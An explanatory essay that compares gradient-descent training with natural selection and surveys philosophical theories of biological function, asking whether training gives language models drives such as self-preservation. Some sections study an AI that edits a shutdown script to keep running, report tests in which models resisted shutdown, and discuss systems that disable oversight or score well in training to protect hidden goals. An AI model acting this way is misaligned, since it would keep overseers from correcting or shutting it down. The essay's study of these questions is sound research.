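# Does gradient-based training select for goal-directed drives as natural selection does?

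## Two processes that shape behaviour without a plan for it

Animals flee from predators, store food and defend territory, though nobody designed them to. Biologists explain such behaviour by natural selection, the change in a population that follows when heritable variants differ in survival and reproduction. Engineers who build an artificial neural network choose its size, its training material and a numerical measure of success. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in small steps that improve the score. The engineers do not write the resulting behaviour. *Persona selection model*, a short article from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes AI assistants as "grown".

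Natural selection and gradient descent both build up behaviour that no one specified, so researchers have asked whether gradient descent could give a network the tendencies that natural selection gave animals, especially the tendency to preserve themselves and gather resources. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews tests in which language models resisted being switched off in deliberately difficult scenarios. These results are hard to interpret because a model could come to act this way for more than one reason.

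### Natural selection

Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation). Those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce in a given environment (differential fitness). Offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heritability). While all three conditions hold, the population evolves.

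Consider hares. Some bolt at the first rustle in the grass and others wait to see what made it. If early bolters escape foxes more often, and if their young also tend to bolt early, early bolting will spread. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, gives the standard formula for a trait with two variants. If a share p of the population has the favoured variant, and that variant carries a fitness advantage s, then in one generation the share grows by

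Δp = s·p·(1 − p) / (1 + s·p)

With an advantage of 0.1, early bolters would go from 10 per cent of the hares to about 10.9 per cent in a single generation, and to 90 per cent after about 46. No hare has to understand what foxes do to slow hares, and nothing in the process looks ahead. (Whether the bolting is therefore "for" escaping foxes depends on one's theory of function, which philosophers dispute.)

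The three conditions can be met with any mechanism of inheritance, without competition for scarce resources, and even without organisms. Lewontin points out that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth if one strain divides faster. In experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues, RNA molecules multiplied in a solution that contained a copying enzyme, and occasional copying errors produced mutants. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, one resistant mutant doubled in number every 2.0 minutes, while the original type took 4.1 minutes.

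Natural selection requires something that reproduces. In a 1985 restatement of his conditions for evolution by natural selection, quoted in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called them necessary as well as sufficient, and described differential fitness in terms of numbers of offspring. A neural network in training leaves no offspring, which is the most obvious difference between the two processes.

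### Gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, often billions. To train one, developers define a loss, a number that is high when the network's output is bad and low when it is good. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

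new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step.

A network with one weight illustrates the rule. Suppose it multiplies its input by the weight, and its only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6. The weight starts at 1, so the output is 2, an error of 4. If the loss is the squared error, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. The steps shrink as the error shrinks, and the weight approaches 3.

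In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent, which, as Arthur explains, computes the gradient at each step from a random sample of the training data. Like natural selection, it has no foresight, because each step depends only on the slope at the current weights. But unlike mutations, which arise whether or not they help, gradient steps point towards lower loss.

The example above had a correct answer to learn from. Often a system has only a reward that depends on how things turn out, and training it this way is called reinforcement learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, contrasts two systems. AlexNet, an image classifier, assigns probabilities to 1,000 categories for each picture and then receives the right label. Its answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, receives only the change in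 the game score after each move, and its moves help to determine its next input. A move may earn no points but still be the only way to reach a position where points are available.

DQN copes with this by keeping an estimate of how much future reward each move will lead to. After a move it corrects that estimate in the direction of

reward received + discount × estimated value of the best next move − old estimate

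Suppose a move earns 0 points but leads to a position where the best next move has an estimated value of 10. With a discount of 0.9 and an old estimate of 0 for the first move, the correction is +9, so the program becomes more likely to make that move even though it earned no points directly. Over many games, the program learns to value the moves that earn points, then the earlier moves that made them possible.

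### How developers train a language model

Language models go through several kinds of training in sequence. The Olmo 3 family is a convenient example because its developers, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data and the timetable. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that training the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Pretraining and its extensions took roughly 47 of those days, and the remaining stages took about nine.

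In pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Gradient descent then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. The largest Olmo 3 model trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens this way before moving on to smaller collections rich in mathematics, code and long documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked multiplication correctly requires knowing how to multiply, and that continuing a story about two colleagues who want the same job requires some model of what each of them wants. After pretraining alone, a model can therefore write in the voice of characters with fears and plans.

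Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but trains the model on pairs of prompts and good responses. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on identifying the texts a model was trained on, this stage teaches the model to follow instructions and give well-formatted answers. The fine-tuning dataset for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, had about 939,000 prompts. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers included responses with long written-out reasoning.

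Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization, the method used in both Olmo generations, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses. The judge can be another model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes using OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and obedience to instructions.

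The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer by a fixed rule, and a correct answer earns a reward. OLMo 2's developers applied RLVR to prompts with checkable answers, including school mathematics problems, and Ettinger and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning to code and general chat. When the reward depends mainly on the final answer, training can strengthen whatever steps led to that answer, including steps the developers would not have approved had they seen them.

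### Drives and goals

A drive, as used here, is a standing tendency to bring about a kind of outcome, such as staying in operation, across many situations. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro established the word in discussions of AI. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) used it for tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, Omohundro (2013) likened them to the drives of humans and animals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) called the word misleading because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. He gave the example that people do not have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so is useful. The objection is fair, so "drive" implies no feeling here.

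A final goal is an outcome a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve something else. In Chin's example, a computer's only final goal is to win at chess, so staying switched on until the game ends is an instrumental goal. For humans, survival is usually a final goal too, so the same outcome can be either kind of goal.

A drive can also exist without a goal of either kind. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an Alignment Forum essay, describes a network with a rule that amounts to "if there is trash near the centre of view, grab it". A machine with that rule will reliably pick up trash, though nothing in the rule represents a clean floor.

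### Three routes to self-preserving behaviour

Suppose a language model working on a long task finds a notice that a script will soon shut it down, and edits the script so that the model keeps running. This is self-preservation in the behavioural sense. It could have come from reinforcement, reasoning or imitation.

Reinforcement means that the behaviour itself raised the score in training. A program that earns points only while it is still in the game can learn to stay in the game, even if survival itself earns nothing, because credit for later points flows back to earlier actions, as Butlin describes. Language-model training uses different algorithms from DQN's, but in the simplest of them, according to *The behavioral selection model*, reward strengthens the actions in a successful attempt and the patterns inside the network that favoured those actions. The reinforced pattern may be broader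 than self-protection. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems, has suggested that training on mathematics and coding problems rewards models for getting around obstacles, as Chin reports. Such a model might treat a shutdown script as another obstacle.

A system can come to protect itself through reasoning, if it pursues some other goal and works out that survival serves it. The goal may come from training or from an instruction that a user has just typed. The system needs only a goal that it can achieve later and enough understanding to see that being switched off would prevent this. This can happen without a survival instinct or any earlier reward for self-protection. A system with a long-range goal would also have a reason to score well during training, since otherwise training might remove the goal.

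These two processes are easy to confuse. The *AI Goals Forecast* from AI 2027, a project that sets out scenarios for AI development, treats useful intermediate goals such as power and resources as a special case of goals that correlate with reward in training. A footnote in *The behavioral selection model* distinguishes them more sharply. Gathering resources within a coding task can help cause the reward, whereas a system can obtain long-term power only later, if training has left the system's motives in place.

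Imitation means the model copies the behaviour from text. People wrote most of that text, and people are evolved creatures who fear death and write about it. They have also written many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. In one test, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, using words about hiding a secret goal. The model completed the sentence by naming the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. The researchers consider it extremely implausible that the later training stages encouraged that goal, and think the model drew on familiar depictions of AI.

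All three accounts fit the edited shutdown script equally well, but they make different predictions about other cases. If imitation is responsible, the behaviour should already appear in a model that has had only pretraining, and it should change when developers change the pretraining text. Imitation cannot explain self-protection in a network that starts from random weights and learns from reward alone, as some programs did to become superhuman at chess and Go.

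If reinforcement produces self-preservation, the behaviour should grow during the training stages that use reward and be strongest in situations that resemble the training tasks. It may persist as a habit even where survival no longer achieves anything. If the behaviour comes from reasoning, it should be more flexible. A system that protects itself to complete a task should use methods it never practised, and should stop once the task is finished or another system can complete it. Bostrom notes that software agents able to copy themselves may have little need to preserve any particular copy.

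The difference matters most after training ends. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that systems with quite different motives can behave identically in training and then differently in use. A system that seeks long-run power might try to disable oversight when it gets the chance, while a system with a mix of habits fitted to its training tasks is unlikely to competently carry out a strategy that has no precedent.

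Real models may well combine the routes. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse what a network already contains, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones to many purposes. Reward could then strengthen a pattern of self-protection that the model first learned from a novel. A test showing that the pattern grew under reinforcement would not show where it came from.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow examines the thesis formally in *Instrumental Divergence*. One objection is that drives require evolution. On this view, animals protect themselves because they descend from animals that did, and a network has no such ancestry. Bostrom agrees that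 an artificial mind need not care intrinsically about food, injury or offspring, but maintains that it could still value its own survival as a means to its other goals.

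## What it means for a trait to be for something

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. In 1616 the physician William Harvey called the pumping its "chief function", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*. Nobody calls the noise its function, although the heart makes it just as regularly and doctors find it useful. If we say that a hare's bolting is for escaping foxes, or that a machine's resistance to shutdown is for something, "for" should mean roughly what it means when we say that hearts are for pumping. Philosophers of biology have disagreed about that meaning for more than fifty years.

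*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) lists three things a theory of function should explain. First, functions differ from lucky accidents. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only the breathing is a function. Second, naming a function can explain why a trait exists, as when biologists argue that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Third, a part can have a function it cannot perform, since a diseased heart is still supposed to pump. Philosophers call this last feature normativity, though it has nothing to do with ethics.

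### Selected effects

A heart has to exist before it can pump, so it is hard to see how pumping could explain why there are hearts. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) reviews two earlier attempts at such an explanation. Carl Hempel considered deducing the heart's presence from the body's need for circulation, but saw that the deduction fails because something else, such as an artificial pump, could circulate the blood. Ernest Nagel treated the part as necessary for the result, but a person with a healthy right kidney doesn't need the left one, which still has the function of removing waste.

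Larry Wright's article "Functions" (1973) took a different approach, and Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits it with decisively changing the direction of the debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives Wright's analysis in its 1976 form. The function of X is Z if and only if:

- Z is a result of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

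The heart's pumping meets both conditions. Its noise meets only the first, since hearts are not there because they thump. Wright wanted the formula to fit tools as well as organs, even organs as creationists explain them, so its "because" does not refer specifically to natural selection.

Karen Neander in 1983 and Ruth Millikan in 1984 independently made selection part of the definition of function. In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), Neander defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The idea may be older. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, credits it to Goblot, a French philosopher who observed in 1899 that blood cells bind carbon monoxide as well as oxygen, but that only binding oxygen is their function.

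*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a broader definition. Roughly, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that had some effect, and it exists partly because they had that effect. A thing can also have a derived function, which it inherits from whatever produced it. For example, if an octopus takes on a skin pattern that no octopus has had before, the pattern has the derived function of hiding the animal because the mechanism that produced it has that function.

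Hearts exist today partly because natural selection favoured ancestral animals whose hearts pumped better. This is an ordinary historical explanation, with the cause before the effect, because the pumping that explains a heart today happened long ago in ancestral hearts.

The same history makes malfunction possible. A diseased heart is still for pumping because it descends from hearts that pumped. A trait can even fail most of the time. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, repeats Millikan's example of sperm, which exist to fertilise eggs although most never do.

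If a trait's function depends on its history, we need to specify how much of that history counts. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, yet flippers are not for flying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith argued that only recent selection determines a trait's function. On this view, a trait that has stopped changing still has a function if selection continues to remove harmful mutations as they appear.

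Critics also pointed out that Harvey knew nothing of natural selection and so cannot have meant this by "function". Millikan replies that the definition is a theory of what functions are, just as "H₂O" is a theory of what water is, and people could talk about water before they knew any chemistry. Neander instead defends the definition as an analysis of what present-day biologists mean.

### Selection of and selection for

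Hearts that pump blood also make noise, so natural selection preserved the noise along with the pumping. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober explained why this does not make noise a function of the heart. He describes a toy containing balls of several sizes, each size a different colour. Inside are layers with holes, and the holes are smaller in each lower layer. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the lowest level. There has been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small size, because size is what let them through.

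"Selection of" thus refers to the things that came through, and "selection for" refers to the property that caused them to come through. If someone painted the green balls red, they would still fall to the bottom. A silent heart that pumped equally well would presumably have served its owner just as well. So there was selection of noisy hearts but selection for pumping, and only pumping is a selected effect. Such comparisons can be hard to make in practice when two properties always occur together.

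Cummins had already objected that selection cannot explain why any particular animal has a heart. An animal has a heart because it inherited genes that specify one, and it inherits those genes whatever the heart goes on to do. Cummins writes of such genetic plans that "natural selection cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". His example is the contractile vacuole, a small structure that pumps excess water out of single-celled organisms in fresh water. Some marine species have it too, although they have no excess water to remove. Cummins argues that the vacuole's presence almost certainly has the same explanation in both groups, even though it does not have the same function.

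Sober also held that selection explains the make-up of populations, not the traits of individuals. Capraru accepts this but thinks a historical theory is still tenable. A particular animal exists because its ancestors lived long enough to breed, and they did so partly because their hearts pumped. This connects the animal's heart to earlier pumping, but the explanation no longer needs rivals with worse hearts, so it is no longer strictly an explanation by selection.

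### Causal roles

Cummins's own theory drops the demand that functions explain why things are there. In science, Cummins argues, people mention the function of a part to explain what the whole system can do. On an assembly line, each worker's function is whatever that worker contributes to the line's ability to turn out the product. More exactly, x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to some analysis of s's capacity to do G, when

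- x is able to do F in s, and
- the analysis adequately explains s's capacity to do G partly by citing x's capacity to do F.

Let x be the heart, F be pumping, s be the circulatory system and G be the transport of food, oxygen and waste. Pumping is then a function of the heart, which Harvey could establish by dissection and experiment without knowing where hearts came from.

The noise is harder to exclude from the heart's functions. The parts of the circulatory system together make a "circulatory noise", and the heart's beating explains why that noise throbs and why its tempo varies. The heart might therefore seem to have the function of producing a throbbing sound. Cummins replies that such an analysis has little value when the capacities of the parts are nearly as complicated as the capacity of the whole, and of the same kind, and when the arrangement of the parts explains little. Explaining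 a noise by smaller noises does badly on all three counts, while explaining how a brain solves logic problems by the activity of simple cells does well.

Cummins admits that this is a matter of degree. It also depends on what one is trying to explain. In an account of how a mother's heartbeat calms a baby, making noise could count as a function of the heart.

Critics think the theory allows too many functions. Millikan observes that clouds have the function of making rain in an analysis of the water cycle, although they have no purpose. *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts* (Bourgeois, 2014) gives the example of Jupiter, which some astronomers think shields the Earth by sweeping up meteors, though nobody supposes that Jupiter is there for that purpose.

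Malfunction is a more serious difficulty for Cummins's definition, which requires that a part be able to do its job, so a heart too diseased to pump would lose the function of pumping. Dong and Piccinini's *Rethinking Biological Functions* summarises a recent reply by Brandon Conley, that a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. Millikan had already argued against this kind of appeal to similarity. A broken thing does not fall under a standard merely because it resembles things that work, just as driftwood is not an oar merely because it is shaped like one.

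The theory has an advantage where usefulness and ability come apart. Suppose pigeons lived without predators and with food always nearby, so that flying only wasted their energy. Cummins notes that biologists would still say the wings enable the birds to fly, and would still want to know how. Many philosophers, Garson and Capraru among them, therefore accept both kinds of function. A causal role explains what a system can do, and a selected effect explains why the part exists. (Readers of Cummins's article should know that it uses "selected-effects" for a different group of theories, those that pick out certain effects of a part as its functions.)

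### Teleonomy

Biologists had a practical version of the same problem. They saw that animals' behaviour was directed at ends, but the traditional word for this, "teleological", suggested that a future goal causes present behaviour or that a mind planned it. Colin Pittendrigh, a biologist who studied internal clocks, remarked in 1958 that colleagues would say a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but would not say that it came ashore *to* lay them. He proposed "teleonomic" so that biologists could describe behaviour as directed at an end without accepting the end as a cause.

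The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave the word a narrower meaning in papers of 1961 and 1974. He called a process teleonomic if a program directs it towards an end, where a program is information laid down beforehand that controls the process. The growth of a heart in an embryo qualifies because a genetic program guides it, but the fall of a stone does not, because the stone reaches its end point through physical law alone. The program could come from evolution, learning or human design, and Mayr counted even the weight inside a loaded die as a simple program.

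Selected-effects function depends entirely on origins, whereas a process can be teleonomic under Mayr's definition whether or not the mechanism steering it exists because of where it steers. Mayr's notion of a "program" also seems too broad, since it covers a loaded die, which is steered by its weight in much the way that a stone is steered by gravity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers still use the word "teleonomic" more loosely, for functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions.

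### Contributions to goals and to upkeep

Christopher Boorse, in *Wright on functions* (1976), defended the view that a part's function is its contribution to the goals of the system it belongs to. "Goal" here has a technical meaning from the study of control systems. A homing missile has its target as a goal because it corrects its course when something deflects it. Organisms likewise adjust in ways that keep them alive and reproducing, and the heart's pumping contributes to survival and reproduction while its noise does not. Bigelow and Pargetter, in *Functions*, proposed a related theory based on a trait's contribution to fitness. Accidental contributions can be a problem for such theories. Dong and Piccinini imagine a headache that sends someone out to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office. They answer that only regular contributions by a type of trait count, so headaches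 do not acquire the function of saving people from bombs.

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno set out the organisational view in 2009. It holds that a part's function is its contribution to a system that maintains itself and thereby maintains the part. The heart pumps blood, the blood feeds the body, and the body keeps the heart alive. The heart's noise does not help maintain the body, so it is not a function. As on the selected-effects view, the heart is in a sense there because it pumps, but the explanation lies within one lifetime. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez pointed out in 2015 that sperm and eggs are a problem for the organisational view because they help build another organism. They argue that the view can deal with such cases only by becoming a theory about past generations.

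### Difficult cases

Boorse's best-known argument against Wright concerns a gas leak. A scientist notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine, but breathes in the gas and passes out before repairing it. The break lets gas escape, and it is still there because the escaping gas stopped the scientist from mending it. By Wright's formula, the function of the break is to release gas, which seems absurd. Wright later conceded a similar case, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him letting go. The amended theory requires the effect to be a benefit of some kind, which in evolution means an adaptive one. Neander and Millikan can give a simpler reply. Keeping itself in existence does not give the leak a selected effect, because the leak has no ancestors and there is no population of hoses in which leaky ones outcompeted the others.

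In another case, from 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that a freak event in a swamp assembled stray molecules into an exact physical copy of him, known as Swampman. Swampman's heart would pump like any other, so it would have the usual function on the causal-role, goal-contribution and organisational views, but none on the selected-effects theory, because it has no history of selection. Millikan, discussing a double of this kind, accepts that even when the double scratches an itch, the scratching has no proper function.

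Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which has enough of the marks of gold to mislead competent speakers. Millikan argues that in the actual world nothing so well organised for its own survival has ever appeared without the right kind of history, so present organisation is excellent evidence of function but does not constitute it. Those who think the double's heart is plainly for pumping will say that this changes the subject, but their intuition is less secure about malfunction. If the double's heart had formed with a hole in it, there would be no earlier hearts in its lineage to show that the hole was a defect. A defender of causal roles could only compare it with other people's hearts, and Millikan denies that resemblance is enough.

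Parasites show that a trait's function need not benefit the body in which the trait occurs. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that breeds in cats, changes the behaviour of infected mice in a way that helps it spread. Capraru argues that the organisational view wrongly implies that this behaviour has no function, because it helps to maintain neither the mouse nor the combination of mouse and parasite. On the selected-effects theory, the behaviour has the function of spreading the parasite, because earlier parasites that produced it spread more. A defender of the organisational view could include the cat and the parasite's whole life cycle in the system, but Capraru regards that sort of change as ad hoc.

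New mutations pose a problem for the selected-effects theory. Dong and Piccinini describe a bacterium that can digest a new kind of sugar because of a new mutation. The ability helps the bacterium survive straight away, but it has not yet been selected for, so under the selected-effects theory it has no function. They find this counterintuitive. Goblot had in effect answered the objection in 1900 by separating usefulness from purpose. A new trait is useful by accident, and once selection has spread it because of that usefulness, it is there for that use. If the bacterium's descendants outgrow their rivals on the new sugar, digesting it becomes a function. A causal-role theorist can call it a function before then, which is another reason for keeping both notions.

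### Selection without reproduction

Garson's generalised theory keeps the historical approach but drops the requirement that functional things descend from copies of themselves. It starts from trial-and-error learning, as when a caged animal runs, jumps and pulls a lever. Pulling the lever brings food, so the animal comes to pull it more often. "Because it brings food" is a correct explanation of why the animal pulls the lever, and it explains the behaviour by citing its effect. Millikan counts this as copying, with each pull modelled on earlier pulls. Garson thinks it may be more natural to say that one disposition lasted while others faded. The explanation works equally well either way, so copying doesn't seem to matter.

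Garson therefore defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Differential retention means that some things last while their rivals do not. The main example is synapses (the junctions through which nerve cells signal to other cells), which can compete even though they do not reproduce.

In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel deprived kittens of sight in one eye from birth. Over the following months, most cells in the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye, and they stayed that way even after the deprived eye could see. Disuse alone would not explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept many cells that responded to both. The active connections had apparently displaced the inactive ones. On Garson's theory, the surviving synapses acquired the function of carrying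 visual information from the good eye, within one animal's lifetime.

Millikan could reach nearly the same result by treating the functions that arise from competition between synapses as derived functions, inherited from the brain's evolved capacity to rewire itself. Garson objects that this keeps a restriction on which kinds of selection create functions, and that nobody has justified the restriction. If selection creates functions because it explains why a trait is there, separates functions from accidents and makes failure possible, then competition between synapses creates them too. This argument should persuade people who accept the selected-effects theory for those reasons, but it gives people who prefer causal-role theories no reason to change their minds.

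One objection is that the theory allows far too many functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, so the theory seems to make hardness a function of rocks. In a 2004 book, Tim Lewens discussed how waves and currents sort pebbles by size along a shore, and concluded that looking for a principled line between such sorting and true function is a waste of time. Garson replies that selection happens only in a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. One rock on a beach usually makes no difference to how long another lasts.

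Neander then raised the case of a pile of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Here the rocks do affect one another, so Garson adds a requirement of high "linkage", an idea from the philosopher John Matthewson. Linkage is the number of pairs that affect each other's chances, divided by the number of possible pairs. In a triangular stack of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, so linkage is 0.4. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, and within two weeks only one remains. The connections to each fibre all compete with one another for a single place, so linkage is close to 1. Garson suggests either setting a threshold, perhaps 0.5, or treating function as a matter of degree, and admits that any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

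The measure also depends on which things one counts. Garson estimates the linkage of an entire region of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, at about 0.08, well below that of the rocks, and replies that the relevant population is only the small group of synapses competing for the same target. But a critic can choose small groups too. Two rocks grinding against each other form the only possible pair, which gives a linkage of 1. The ratio can't exclude these rocks, so Garson has to exclude them on the ground that, unlike synapses on a muscle fibre, they don't compete for the same place.

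Under Hebb's rule, a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when one repeatedly activates the other, whether or not any other connection weakens. Garson holds that this can amplify an existing function but cannot create a new one, because the connection has not won out over any other. Gradient descent also strengthens and weakens connections that stay in place. If Garson is right, whether training can give a network functions depends on whether parts of the network compete with one another.

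## Whether training gives a network functions or goals

Developers usually train a single network, which has no parents, offspring or rivals, so any population of the kind Garson requires would have to be inside it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophy paper on language models, doesn't require a population. It describes training as a form of artificial selection, and holds that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss. But animals have hearts because animals with better hearts outlasted animals with worse ones, and it isn't obvious what a configuration of weights has outlasted.

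The weights themselves might be the population. Each weight's gradient depends on the values of many others, so weights affect how long other weights keep their values, and Garson allows a population's members to help one another as well as compete. But weights don't displace one another. All of them remain after training, with new values, whereas a young rat loses some of its nerve connections.

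A network's possible responses are a better candidate. Suppose a robot at a junction turns left half the time and right half the time. If training rewards left turns and raises their probability to 60 per cent, the probability of turning right has to fall to 40 per cent. The two responses compete, as behaviours do in the trial-and-error learning that Garson counts as selection.

Kingsbury's *Learning and Selection* (2008) concludes that some learning processes are selection processes but many are not. Garson notes that an animal can pick up a behaviour by copying another animal, with no selection involved. When the image classifier AlexNet trains on a photograph labelled "panda", the probability of "panda" also rises while the combined probability of the other 999 categories falls. But the label would have been the same whatever AlexNet had answered, so this is closer to copying an answer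 than to finding one that works. Garson also presents the theory as an account of biological functions, not of artefacts, so applying it to networks extends it.

### Selection with only one individual

Arthur uses no population. One of Arthur's models, adapted from Richard Dawkins, is a single combination lock that is never copied. It has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. If someone spins all the wheels once a second, a particular 23-letter phrase will take about 10²⁵ years to appear. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the phrase takes about ten minutes, because even finding the letters one at a time needs only about 26 × 23 = 598 spins.

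Arthur calls this process cumulative selection. It applies to any system with features whose values can change, and the system's state is the list of current values. It has three conditions:

- Variation: the values vary randomly over time.
- Differential persistence: some states last longer than others.
- Memory: how long a state lasts is similar to how long recent states lasted.

Changes that make the state more persistent last longer than changes that make it less persistent, so the system spends most of its time in persistent states. Memory lets it build on what it already has. Natural selection in a population is a special case of this process. Guessing a whole phrase afresh each time is not an example because it has no memory. A sieve, such as Sober's toy with the coloured balls, is not an example either, because it only filters what was there at the start.

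Arthur argues that stochastic gradient descent meets all three conditions, with the network as the system and its weights as the features. Each step changes the weights, partly at random because the training data is chosen randomly, and this supplies variation. Weights usually change quickly when they are far from their best values, because the loss is steep there, and barely change when they are close, so better settings persist for longer. A small learning rate supplies memory by keeping each new setting close to the last.

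The one-weight network described earlier illustrates persistence. Its weight starts at 1, and each step moves it 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 3. The weight leaves the range between 1 and 1.5 in a single step, but after six steps it is within 0.1 of 3, and it stays there.

The same network also shows a weakness in the argument. With one training example, there is no random sampling and so no random variation, yet the weight reaches the right value because it follows the gradient. Arthur acknowledges that the gradient biases the variation, and compares this with selective breeding, in which people control how the offspring vary and Lewontin's conditions still hold. Arthur thinks that counting such biased searches as cumulative selection does "little harm".

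The comparison between training and breeding is only partly convincing. A dog breeder chooses which puppies to breed from in a varied litter. Gradient descent calculates an improvement to the network's weights and applies it, without trying and rejecting alternatives. A program that changed the weights at random and kept only the changes that lowered the loss would be much more like breeding. However, there are proofs that under some conditions the average of many such trials is close to a gradient step.

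A weight can also persist without being useful. If a weight has no effect on the output, its slope is zero, so plain gradient descent does not change it, and it persists as well as a weight that is exactly right. Arthur's conditions help to explain how training can produce complicated and finely tuned networks, but they do not establish that any particular weight is there because of what it does, which a selected-effects theorist needs to show.

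In training, a setting of the weights persists, not a running system that could die. Arthur also gives the example of the ratio of males to females in a population, which lasts longer near 50:50 than far from it but has no survival instinct. Developers can stop a training run, save the weights and resume a week later without changing which settings last. An animal that dies before breeding leaves no offspring, so natural selection strongly favours staying alive at least until then. Training favours staying in operation only if being stopped reduces the network's reward or raises its loss.

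### Functions that come from feedback

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a way to attribute functions to learned behaviour without first finding a population. Shea argues that an outcome can become a function when natural selection or learning from feedback stabilises it. In learning, the system comes to produce the outcome because of its effects. Shea adds that an outcome can also become a function by helping an organism persist. *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, a review of the book, gives the example of earthworms, whose burrowing makes the soil more suitable for them. Shea is mainly interested in robust outcomes, which a system produces from a range of inputs and under a range of conditions.

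Butlin applies this to machine learning. Training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones, so features of a network can have functions. But the chlorine leak in Boorse's example also persists because of its effects, so attributing functions on this basis alone risks being too generous. Butlin replies that learning, unlike a leak, can build up complex adaptations, and that learning processes always come from evolution or design, so they have functions too.

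If training gives parts of a network functions, those parts can also malfunction, and researchers can test for this. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether the model's internal state wrongly marks the subject as plural and, if so, change that state to see whether the verb changes too. If the verb changes, that is good evidence that the state carried false information.

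The functions that a network's internal states acquire depend on the kind of training. Predicting the next word favours states that track grammar, but it is less clear that it favours states that track the world. According to Millière and Buckner, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that fine-tuning on human preferences can favour states that track the world, because people prefer accurate answers and training favours states that help produce them.

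### From functions to goals

A heart has a function but no goals. To find out what more a goal requires, Butlin starts with a theory of action by the philosopher Fred Dretske. For Dretske, a system's output is an action if

- the system has internal states that correlate with some feature of its environment,
- it learns to produce that output when it is in those states, and
- it learns this partly because of the correlation.

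Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets, finds them tasty and learns to eat them whenever it sees them. Its visual system already had a state that correlated with red pellets, and learning made that state cause pecking because of the correlation. Eating the pellets is therefore an action by Dretske's test. A thermostat also responds to its surroundings, but it fails the test because an engineer built in the response rather than the thermostat learning it.

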